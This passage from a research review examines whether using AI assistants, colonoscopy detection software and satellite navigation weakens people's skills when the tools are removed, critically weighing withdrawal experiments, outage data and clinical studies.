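It is less clear what kind of use helped agents learn. The supplier counted an agent as following a suggestion if they pasted it in or typed something very similar, so an agent who thought about every suggestion could get the same score as one who barely read them. New agents also followed more suggestions at first than those with over a year in the job (37% against 30%), and they had more to learn.

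Studies outside customer support suggest that it matters whether people use AI to learn or have it do the work. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. On a test without AI a week later, that group scored 3.9 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 50%. The gain lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. However, students chose how to use it, and only 9% of AI users had mainly let it do the work. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people who stayed mentally involved while using AI did better alone afterwards, but couldn't establish that the involvement was the reason.

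Some experiments, including the arithmetic and reading tests in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, have found that people do worse after losing AI. The support agents, by contrast, had months of practice on real problems, many of which recurred. What an agent learned about payroll in November was probably still correct in January. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that an assistant trained on old chats could teach outdated methods where products change quickly.

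"Generative AI at Work" calls the agents' learning "durable", but the outages lasted a few hours at most, and the agents had usually been using the assistant shortly beforehand. The study therefore shows what agents could do during a brief interruption, but not how much they would have remembered after six months without AI.

### When AI handles the whole chat

Newer systems can talk to customers themselves, which changes the human agent's job. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied one that Alibaba introduced in 2024. The AI answered the customer, looked for a solution and carried it out. A human agent supervised and took over if the AI got stuck, the customer became frustrated or the agent thought it necessary.

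Supervisors have less chance to learn as the earlier agents did, because they no longer choose a reply and see how the customer responds. They also practise less on the routine problems that the AI handles, which would come back to them in an outage. If AI normally handles 80 of every 100 chats, the staff employed for the other 20 would face five times their usual number.

Taking over a conversation halfway through is also different from handling it from the start. When Alibaba's system transferred customers who were already frustrated, workers sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution than when it transferred a technical problem. This may be because a conversation that has gone badly is hard to rescue, and it is weak evidence about whether the workers' skills had declined.

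Wang and colleagues warn that jobs consisting only of supervision could erode skills over time, but their experiment could not test this. It lasted 17 days, and fewer than one chat in ten was suitable for the AI, so workers still handled most chats from beginning to end.

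## Experiments that take AI away on purpose

In a withdrawal study, researchers deliberately take a tool away and observe the effects. Because they plan the removal, they can randomly assign who gets AI first, so the people who lose it are not just those who were keen to adopt it. They can also give everyone the same test afterwards instead of inferring skill from the length of a chat. A control group that never has AI during the study gives them a baseline of non-users, which most outage records lack.

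However, the control participants in these experiments have usually gone without AI only during the study, and many of them probably use chatbots at home. A short experiment therefore measures the effect of a few minutes or hours of AI use, on top of any effect that earlier years of use may have had.

### Fractions with and without GPT-5

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu and colleagues report three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the same three final problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their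 pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

Participants who had lost GPT-5 solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the controls solved 74% and skipped 11%. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of reduced persistence, since wrong answers were not penalised.

The 17-point gap is probably too large, because the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 controls (26%) but only 6 of the 191 AI users (3%). They left out anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. A control who couldn't do fractions would be excluded, but an equally weak participant with GPT-5 could stay in by copying answers. If the excluded controls would have solved 10% of the final problems, including them would lower the control average to 57% and eliminate the gap.

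Liu and colleagues ran a larger experiment to fix this problem. The 667 participants first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers used those results to decide whom to exclude. They removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. The controls also had a sidebar, with worked examples, which disappeared when the AI group lost GPT-5. The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping no longer was.

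In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions like those in the SAT, an American university admissions test. The AI group had GPT-5 for five questions and then answered three without it.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: controls | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, corrected design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
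| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The evidence that people solved fewer problems is stronger than the evidence that they gave up more easily. The corrected fractions experiment, the largest of the three, found no clear difference in skipping. The reading result depends on about 20 skipped questions out of 255, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and in all three experiments the gap in skipping was about half the gap in solving. So even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the shortfall. The rest came from wrong answers, although some of the people who gave them may not have tried very hard.

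Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort. They also suggest that people who rely on AI don't find out what they can do themselves. A simpler explanation for the fractions results is practice. The controls had just done 11 or 12 problems by hand, and one of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, repeated one of these exactly. The AI group had seen that problem too, but many had let GPT-5 solve it. Missing ten minutes of practice is different from losing a skill. The experiments also tested people immediately, so they can't show whether the gap would have lasted until the next day.

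### Answers and hints

In the corrected fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used GPT-5 mainly to get answers, 27% said they had used it for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. Afterwards, those who had asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the controls. This seems to show that asking for answers harms later performance but asking for hints does not.

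But the people who ignored GPT-5 solved 89%, 12 points more than the controls, although both groups had worked without AI. Those who ignored it were therefore probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. If so, the people who asked it for answers may have been weaker or less motivated, in which case some of their shortfall would have appeared even without GPT-5. All the groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but such a short test can miss real differences.

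Experiments that randomly steer people towards one way of using AI provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes, whose own experiment found lasting gains among students who used AI as a tutor, identified six such experiments. In four, learners steered away from ready-made answers or towards more active study scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. The other two found no clear benefit.

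One of the four is a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved their performance in mathematics practice by 48%, but in a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely prevented this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). How people use AI therefore seems to affect what they learn, even if the gap between those who seek answers and those who seek hints exaggerates the effect.

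### Losing help that people expected

People who lose AI may do badly because using it has changed them, or because they had counted on having it. A preregistered experiment, presented in preliminary form in 2026, isolated the second possibility. The researchers randomly assigned 71 undergraduates at a university in the American Midwest to work without AI, to have ChatGPT throughout, or to expect ChatGPT and then find it unavailable because of a staged IT fault. All the students did timed verbal, quantitative and writing tasks based on the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants.

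The students who had expected ChatGPT wrote significantly less and took longer than those who had never expected it. Neither group had used AI during the experiment, so the difference can't come from missed practice or from skill lost during the session. The researchers call this vulnerability "cognitive fragility". They argue that people who expect help plan their work around it, and so do worse when it fails than people who never planned on it. The fake fault may also have distracted or annoyed the students, or left them waiting for a fix, as real outages do.

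This makes outages harder to interpret. If surprise explains some of the gap between the invented support worker's 6 cases and a non-user's 7.5, that part of the gap would disappear on a day when the worker knew in advance that the assistant would be unavailable.

At the end, the researchers offered the students an "advanced AI model" to improve their answers, but it gave wrong ones. Students who had lost ChatGPT were more likely to accept these wrong answers. The researchers conclude that the disruption made students less critical of AI, but these students may also have felt more in need of help because they knew they had written less. With about 24 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects of around 0.8 standard deviations, so all of these results need repeating with more people.

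### Learning to code with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied what people learn from a task that AI can do for them. They did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. They recruited 52 Python programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write full solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

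The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the controls 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 controls ran out of time, but the AI group was not significantly faster on average. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the controls had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

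Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people worked and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
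| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the controls, while the other 12 averaged 33%. Those who asked only about concepts took barely longer than those who had the assistant write everything. But the groups are tiny and people chose how to work, so those who asked for explanations may have been stronger programmers to begin with. Everyone received a flat $150 and instructions to finish as fast as they could, so they had little reason to study the code.

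None of the programmers knew Trio beforehand, so this is a failure to learn rather than deskilling. It could still leave a company less able to cope without AI. A new employee who builds a system with AI and never learns how it works will struggle to repair it during an outage, even if none of their earlier skills have declined.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble getting people to work without AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the group without the assistant used AI anyway, and in the second, after explicit warnings, about 25% did. They moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use other tools, so some of their participants may have cheated. This would distort the results if one group cheated more than the other on the final problems. Contractor and Reyes found that students in their AI group broke the rules more often on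 the test straight after studying, and estimate that this could explain about a fifth of the group's 7-point advantage. Nobody broke the rules a week later, when a smaller advantage remained.

### Why some experiments find no harm

Other experiments have found that people do no worse after losing AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 Argentine adults answered an email from a fictional boss by working out what was wrong with a business. Some had an assistant built on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone explained the cause of the problem and recalled details without AI. Those who had used the assistant did at least as well as the controls. Among less educated participants, they scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than the controls, compared with 1.24 higher while they had the assistant.

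These results don't necessarily contradict the fractions experiments, because the tests involved different tasks. In Argentina, people had to explain a problem they had just worked on, and the assistant's analysis could help with that. In the fractions experiments, most of the final problems were new, so remembering GPT-5's earlier answers was little use. Contractor and Reyes also tested people on the topic they had studied. They calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations in test scores across 14 other studies of AI and learning.

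Tying pay to performance may also affect the results. Cruces and colleagues paid up to about $18 depending on performance, including on the part without AI, and Contractor and Reyes gave lottery tickets for correct answers. Participants in the experiments on fractions, reading and Trio earned the same however well they did. People with no financial reason to try may give up sooner when a task suddenly gets harder. If so, the losses would be smaller in a real job. But these studies differ in many other ways, so confirming this would require varying the pay while keeping the task the same.

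Several studies found that people kept little of AI's benefit once it was gone, but did not become worse than before. For *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran an experiment with 573 people, giving ChatGPT to consultants at Boston Consulting Group for data science tasks outside their expertise. Those with ChatGPT did better on the tasks, but afterwards, without it, they were no better than the others at answering technical questions. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

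In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), 75 people solved logic puzzles before and after a session in which some could request AI help. All three groups got faster, by 1.95 correct objects a minute without AI, 1.66 when help had a high in-game price and 1.32 when it had a low one. The difference between the no-AI and low-price groups is only weakly significant. If it is real, easy access to help slowed learning but did not leave people worse than when they started. Comparing the groups without the first test could not have distinguished slower learning from a loss of skill.

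Very few of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether the effects build up. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* summarises a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, who tested people before and after they used AI in each session. Accuracy before using AI did not detectably improve over the four weeks, while accuracy on new questions immediately after using it declined. If people were no less accurate at the start of each session than in the first week, the decline may be an after-effect of using AI that wears off between sessions.

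### Days and weeks without chatbots

Laboratory tests can't show how people rearrange their work when AI is missing for longer. A four-day diary study by Oh and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, gives more detail about this, although it had no control group and no test of skill. Its ten participants wrote an entry whenever they felt the urge to use a chatbot. The researchers excluded an eleventh who didn't follow the rules. They collected 200 entries and interviewed each participant for about an hour. The number of entries is weak evidence of how often people missed AI, because the instructions asked for at least five a day, and ten people writing five a day for four days would produce exactly 200.

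Besides postponing tasks, participants lowered their standards. A student gave up organising information she would normally have given to a chatbot, and a DJ decided that looking up some equipment wasn't worth the time. An English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime because finding materials took longer than she expected. Several disliked asking colleagues for help. One feared looking like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who asks others about things he could easily look up. But he and another participant found that people sometimes helped more than chatbots did.

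Participants also liked some of the changes. They understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and they felt the results belonged to them. Three said that work they had produced with a chatbot didn't feel like their own. With less time for everything, some realised that they had been handing over tasks central to their profession. But a computer science student decided that a researcher like her didn't need to get better at coding.

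In the view of Oh and colleagues, people had adapted their work to AI, not lost skill. This fits the teacher's misjudged schedule, since her estimates might improve within days. It fits less well with the junior developer who called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug" and blamed his habit of copying code back and forth without understanding it, though he may never have learned to find bugs.

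In a much larger experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. The two-week group became slightly less lonely relative to the one-day group, by 0.1 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Some said they had asked family, friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to AI, much as the Korean diarists did.

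Time spent working did not change significantly. This is weak evidence about dependence, because people may have worked the same hours and got less done, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure output. Also, 19% of the two-week participants who finished the study broke the rules by using AI at least once, which would make the effects of giving it up look smaller.

### People who refuse to work without AI

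Every participant in the two-week experiment had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who needed ChatGPT to keep a job would probably have declined, so the study likely missed some of the most dependent users. The diary study had the same problem on a small scale. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

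METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found that this reluctance had undermined one of its experiments. Its first study, in early 2025, had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025, it began another with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. By then, coding agents had become common, and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One developer didn't complete any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

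Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to one hour and makes no difference to the other five. All ten would take 40 hours by hand and 25 with AI, a saving of 38%. If she holds back three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the seven she submits would take 28 hours by hand and 22 with AI, and the saving appears to be only 21%. The study would underestimate both how much AI helps her and how much she would lose in an outage, even though the random draw worked correctly.

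METR estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (95% interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). It thinks these figures probably understate the speedup and are only very weak evidence of its size. The study had other problems besides reluctance. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, and developers running several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

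The first study may have had a milder version of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The measured slowdown therefore applies to tasks developers were willing to submit, and AI may have been more useful on the others.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to go without AI. It could also choose the tasks itself, so that developers can't hold any back, or assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. The last option would stop developers from choosing tasks according to whether AI helps, but even more developers might refuse to join. Nobody can opt out of an unannounced outage, so its records include people who would never volunteer for a withdrawal study.

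## Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera through a patient's large bowel and looks for growths on its lining. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can develop into cancer, so doctors remove them. Adenomas are easy to overlook, and according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of them in routine practice. Computer-aided detection is AI software that analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. Unlike a chatbot, it only recognises images, and the endoscopist decides whether each marked spot matters.

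Researchers can check whether AI weakens doctors' own ability by studying clinics that use it in only some colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, conducted at four clinics in Poland.

### The adenoma detection rate

The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. An endoscopist who finds adenomas in 50 of 200 patients has a rate of 25%, whether those patients had one adenoma each or five. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

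Nobody knows how many adenomas an endoscopist missed, so the rate reflects the patients' health as well as the doctor's skill:

detection rate = p × s

The adenoma detection rate at the Polish clinics fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they introduced AI. The rate is p × s, where p is the share of patients who have an adenoma and s is the chance that the endoscopist finds at least one in such a patient. If p is 40% and s is 71%, the rate is 28.4%. It falls to 22.4% if s drops to 56%, which would mean that the endoscopist had got worse. It also falls to 22.4% if the endoscopist is just as good but only 31.5% of patients have adenomas.

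### Four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after clinics introduced it in late 2021. After the introduction, the clinics' equipment switched AI on for some days and off for others as part of a randomised trial. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average.

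Before AI was introduced, endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations done without it (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed it.

This study comes closer to measuring lost skill than an outage does, mainly because it includes a score from before adoption, which the invented support worker's office lacked. The endoscopists also regularly worked without the AI, so they had no old routine to remember, and they weren't waiting for it to come back or looking for a substitute. Since the examinations went ahead anyway, the rate measures how well they did the work, not how much they put off.

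However, all four clinics in the study introduced AI within three weeks of one another, so Budzyń and colleagues had no clinics without AI for comparison and could not use difference-in-differences.

### Other explanations for the fall

Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics used the spare capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists, and these patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for age and sex, but less fully for the reasons for the examinations, which were unknown for 35% of patients before the clinics introduced AI and 40% after.

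The examinations done with AI are another reason to suspect that the patients had changed. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of these, also below the original 28.4%. *Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites 28 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 20% in relative terms. With similar patients and unchanged skill, the same increase would have produced a rate of about 34%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that regular exposure to AI had made the endoscopists worse, and that the software only partly made up for it. If so, randomised trials exaggerate AI's benefit, because the doctors in their no-AI groups often use AI with other patients. But fewer adenomas among the later patients would explain both low rates without any loss of skill.

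If endoscopists had searched less carefully, they should have found fewer adenomas per affected patient, but the average among patients with at least one stayed at 1.9. Advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, were also as common as before, which counts against the explanation that the patients were healthier. Both estimates are too imprecise to decide between the two explanations.

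Workload may also have contributed. The study includes 795 examinations from before AI and 1,382 from after, counting those with AI, and it does not record how long endoscopists spent looking. But *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* found no drop in unaided detection over the day at a Montreal hospital, where the rate was 39.4% in an endoscopist's first three examinations and 40.9% in later ones. With AI, the rate dropped from 49.9% to 39.9%. The increase in examinations in Poland may also partly reflect sampling. The four clinics contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations from before AI, which looks more like a target of 200 each than three months of ordinary work, although Budzyń and colleagues mention no target.

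The fall was also uneven. Among the five female endoscopists, detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a fall that could easily be due to chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women account for 26 of these. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more. The clinic with the highest rate beforehand, 39.7%, also had the largest fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to drop back even if nothing has changed.

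If AI did cause the fall, these doctors more likely started to search less carefully than forgot how to recognise an adenoma. The sample contains only about 39 AI-assisted examinations per endoscopist, compared with the thousands they had done before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was on, and one on mammograms in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. Less careful searching would still count as deskilling, but it should be much easier to reverse than lost knowledge.

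Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that when AI reliably spots growths, doctors get less practice at spotting them and may pay more attention to other things, such as making sure the camera sees every fold of the bowel. This could be true, but the Polish study can't show it because it didn't measure whether the endoscopists had got better at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

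### Longer studies in Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no decline after removing AI altogether. The number of endoscopists in Japan comes from the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

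| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all very experienced | 53, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 2,356 | 3,274 |
| When endoscopists worked without AI | Before AI, then on days when it was off | In rooms without AI, while using it in others | Before AI, then after its removal |
| Length of study | 6 months | 3 years | About 3½ years |
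| What counted as a detection | An adenoma | An adenoma | Any polyp (growth) of at least 5 mm |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Maintained | No significant change |

Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo co-authored the Polish and Norwegian studies and an early report of the Japanese one, so these results don't come from rival groups. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), he says that the Polish finding still needs confirmation.

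The early report, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), gives average detection rates of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without. To see whether unaided performance changed, the researchers kept a running score of successes and failures and assessed it in blocks of 50 examinations. Unaided performance improved among endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced, but did not change significantly among those who had started below 25%.

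Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for people to improve through practice, and this could hide a loss of skill. If practice would have raised an endoscopist's rate by 4 points and AI use lowered it by 2, the recorded rate would rise by 2. The result for the weaker endoscopists is less reassuring than it looks, because their rates should have risen anyway, both because of practice and because unusually low rates tend to recover. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, says that the study team included developers of the software. It also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but the Polish study included none.

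The Norwegian trial has a clearer baseline. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Among the experienced endoscopists, detection was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The 95% interval for the change from the first phase to the last runs from a fall of roughly 5 percentage points to a rise of 2. A loss as large as the one in Poland is therefore unlikely, but a loss of 3 or 4 points would fit the results.

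Among the inexperienced endoscopists, detection rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Most of the difference between the first and last figures can be explained by who did the examinations. Three of the seven endoscopists, all with below-average rates to begin with, did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, so the group's figure would have been 35.8% even if everyone had returned to their original rate. They had also gained about 17 months' experience between the first and last phases, so the lack of a clear improvement could mean that AI hindered their learning, or that they had already learned most of what practice could teach them.

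Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegians had stopped, so any careless habits could have worn off during their last phase. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on AI, since they found no more polyps with it. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024) also found no significant gain in adenoma detection among experienced endoscopists.

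The studies also differed in what they counted as a detection, which may matter just as much. If the Polish endoscopists began to miss mainly tiny adenomas, that would fit their steady detection of advanced ones. A similar decline in detecting tiny adenomas in Norway would not show up, because the count there included only polyps of 5 mm or more.

The evidence for trainees is even weaker. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later had a detection rate 5.3 percentage points higher than those who had trained without it. But the study compared only six people, and detection rates vary far more than that between individual endoscopists. Among the experienced Norwegians, rates before AI ranged from 11.6% to 37.3%.

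### Small adenomas and cancers

The adenoma detection rate gives a 3 mm adenoma the same weight as a 20 mm one, so a steady rate does not prove that endoscopists are still finding the most important growths. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Japanese endoscopists had found more large adenomas and more cancers without AI than with it. They suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths.

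In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reported high-grade adenomas, whose cells look most abnormal, at 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, and cancers at 1.8% and 0.7%. These percentages don't match the number of patients and appear to be shares of the growths found. AI helped endoscopists find many more small adenomas, which would lower the share of serious growths even if they missed none of these. Per patient, the rates of high-grade adenomas were similar, with 79 found without AI and 72 with it in groups of 2,356 patients each. Endoscopists found 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, a gap that is harder to dismiss because chance would produce one that large only about 4% of the time.

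The team replied that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, too large for AI to make much difference, so the two groups of patients had probably differed in some way the researchers hadn't measured. This explanation is more convincing than the idea that the AI's on-screen boxes led doctors to overlook 2 cm tumours. But it also means that matching patients on age, sex and the reason for their examination had not made the groups fully comparable, and the Polish study relied on the same kind of adjustment.

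### Separating skill from patients and effort

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works for one period with AI and one without it, in random order. Those who start with AI would show how well endoscopists perform without it after using it. But their period without AI would come later than the others', so a change in patients could again be mistaken for a change in skill.

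A group that never uses AI during the trial would solve this problem. Researchers would first measure each endoscopist's unaided detection rate, then randomly choose which endoscopists use AI for several months. They would then switch it off for everyone and assign patients to endoscopists at random. Any gap between the groups too large to be chance would be an effect of having used AI. An 80% chance of detecting a fall like Poland's would require at least 820 examinations per group, and more in practice, because results from the same endoscopist tend to be similar.

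Researchers could distinguish lost ability from reduced effort by also having all the endoscopists search the same recorded examinations for growths whose positions the researchers already know. Differences between patients would not affect the comparison, and the endoscopists would probably concentrate because they would know they were being tested. A decline on the recordings would suggest lost ability, while a decline only in the clinic would suggest less careful searching.

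Recordings can't test how well someone steers the camera, so a second endoscopist could re-examine some patients immediately and count what the first missed. Tracking detection week by week after the AI is gone would also help, because endoscopists who had merely become careless might recover within days, while those who had lost skill would need practice to regain it.

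## Satellite navigation

The endoscopists in these studies had used AI for three years at most. Satellite navigation has had much longer to change what people and countries can do without it. The American Global Positioning System (GPS) became fully operational in 1995, and Russia, China and the European Union now run similar networks. A driver who always follows a phone may lose the habit of finding the way without one. A country may switch off the radio transmitters that guided its ships before GPS, leaving even a skilled crew with fewer alternatives if GPS fails.

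### Finding the way

Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had people walk six routes using a GPS device, a paper map or only their memory of being shown the way. The GPS users walked further and stopped more often than the other two groups. They also walked more slowly and drew less accurate maps afterwards than the people who had been shown the way. According to The Psychologist, the researchers suggested this might be because people weren't used to the device, its screen was often too small to show both their position and their destination, and they looked down at it instead of around them. Only the last explanation is likely to apply to someone using a phone today.

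Nova (2008), in *GPS versus maps versus direct experience*, quotes a warning that anyone whose batteries failed would be instantly lost. The experiment didn't test that, but it is plausible for an unfamiliar place. *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools* lists several other studies in which people with navigation tools learned less about the layout of an area than people who used maps or walked the routes unaided. Like the programmers who never learned Trio, the people with navigation tools had failed to learn something rather than lost a skill.

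Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, looked for a lasting effect. They interviewed 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, to estimate how many hours each had used GPS, and tested them in two virtual mazes without it. In one maze, 12 paths led away from a platform surrounded by landmarks such as pyramids. Participants saw the paths in pairs and learned which one in each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently for two test trials. Someone who had learned "go left when I see the pyramids" would now go wrong, but someone who had learned where the object was in relation to the pyramids would still find it. After the other maze, participants drew a map from memory.

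About three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. The table gives the correlations with GPS use. A negative number means that heavier users did worse or that their scores got worse. An asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Outcome | Lifetime GPS use and score (50 drivers) | GPS use since the first test and change in score (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First trial with new pairs | −0.22* | +0.05 |
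| Second trial with new pairs | −0.08 | −0.68* |
| Map drawn from memory | −0.22* | −0.52* |
| Landmarks used | −0.21* | −0.32* |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26* | −0.57 |

A correlation of −0.22 is small, and means GPS use accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores (0.22²). The correlations in the follow-up are larger but very imprecise, and the one of −0.68 could plausibly be anywhere from −0.91 to −0.10. The two sets of results differ for the maze with the paired paths. GPS use was related to the first trial but not the second among the 50 drivers, and to the second but not the first among the 13. The results for drawing maps and using landmarks are more consistent.

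Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that GPS use probably caused the decline, because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction as worse than other people's. If poor navigators had turned to GPS for help, one would expect them to have rated themselves lower. But these ratings did not reliably reflect performance in the mazes. They were not significantly related to any score in the maze that participants drew, and people who rated themselves highly did worse on the second trial with new pairs. Some drivers may therefore have used GPS more because they already had a weak spatial memory, without realising that it was weak.

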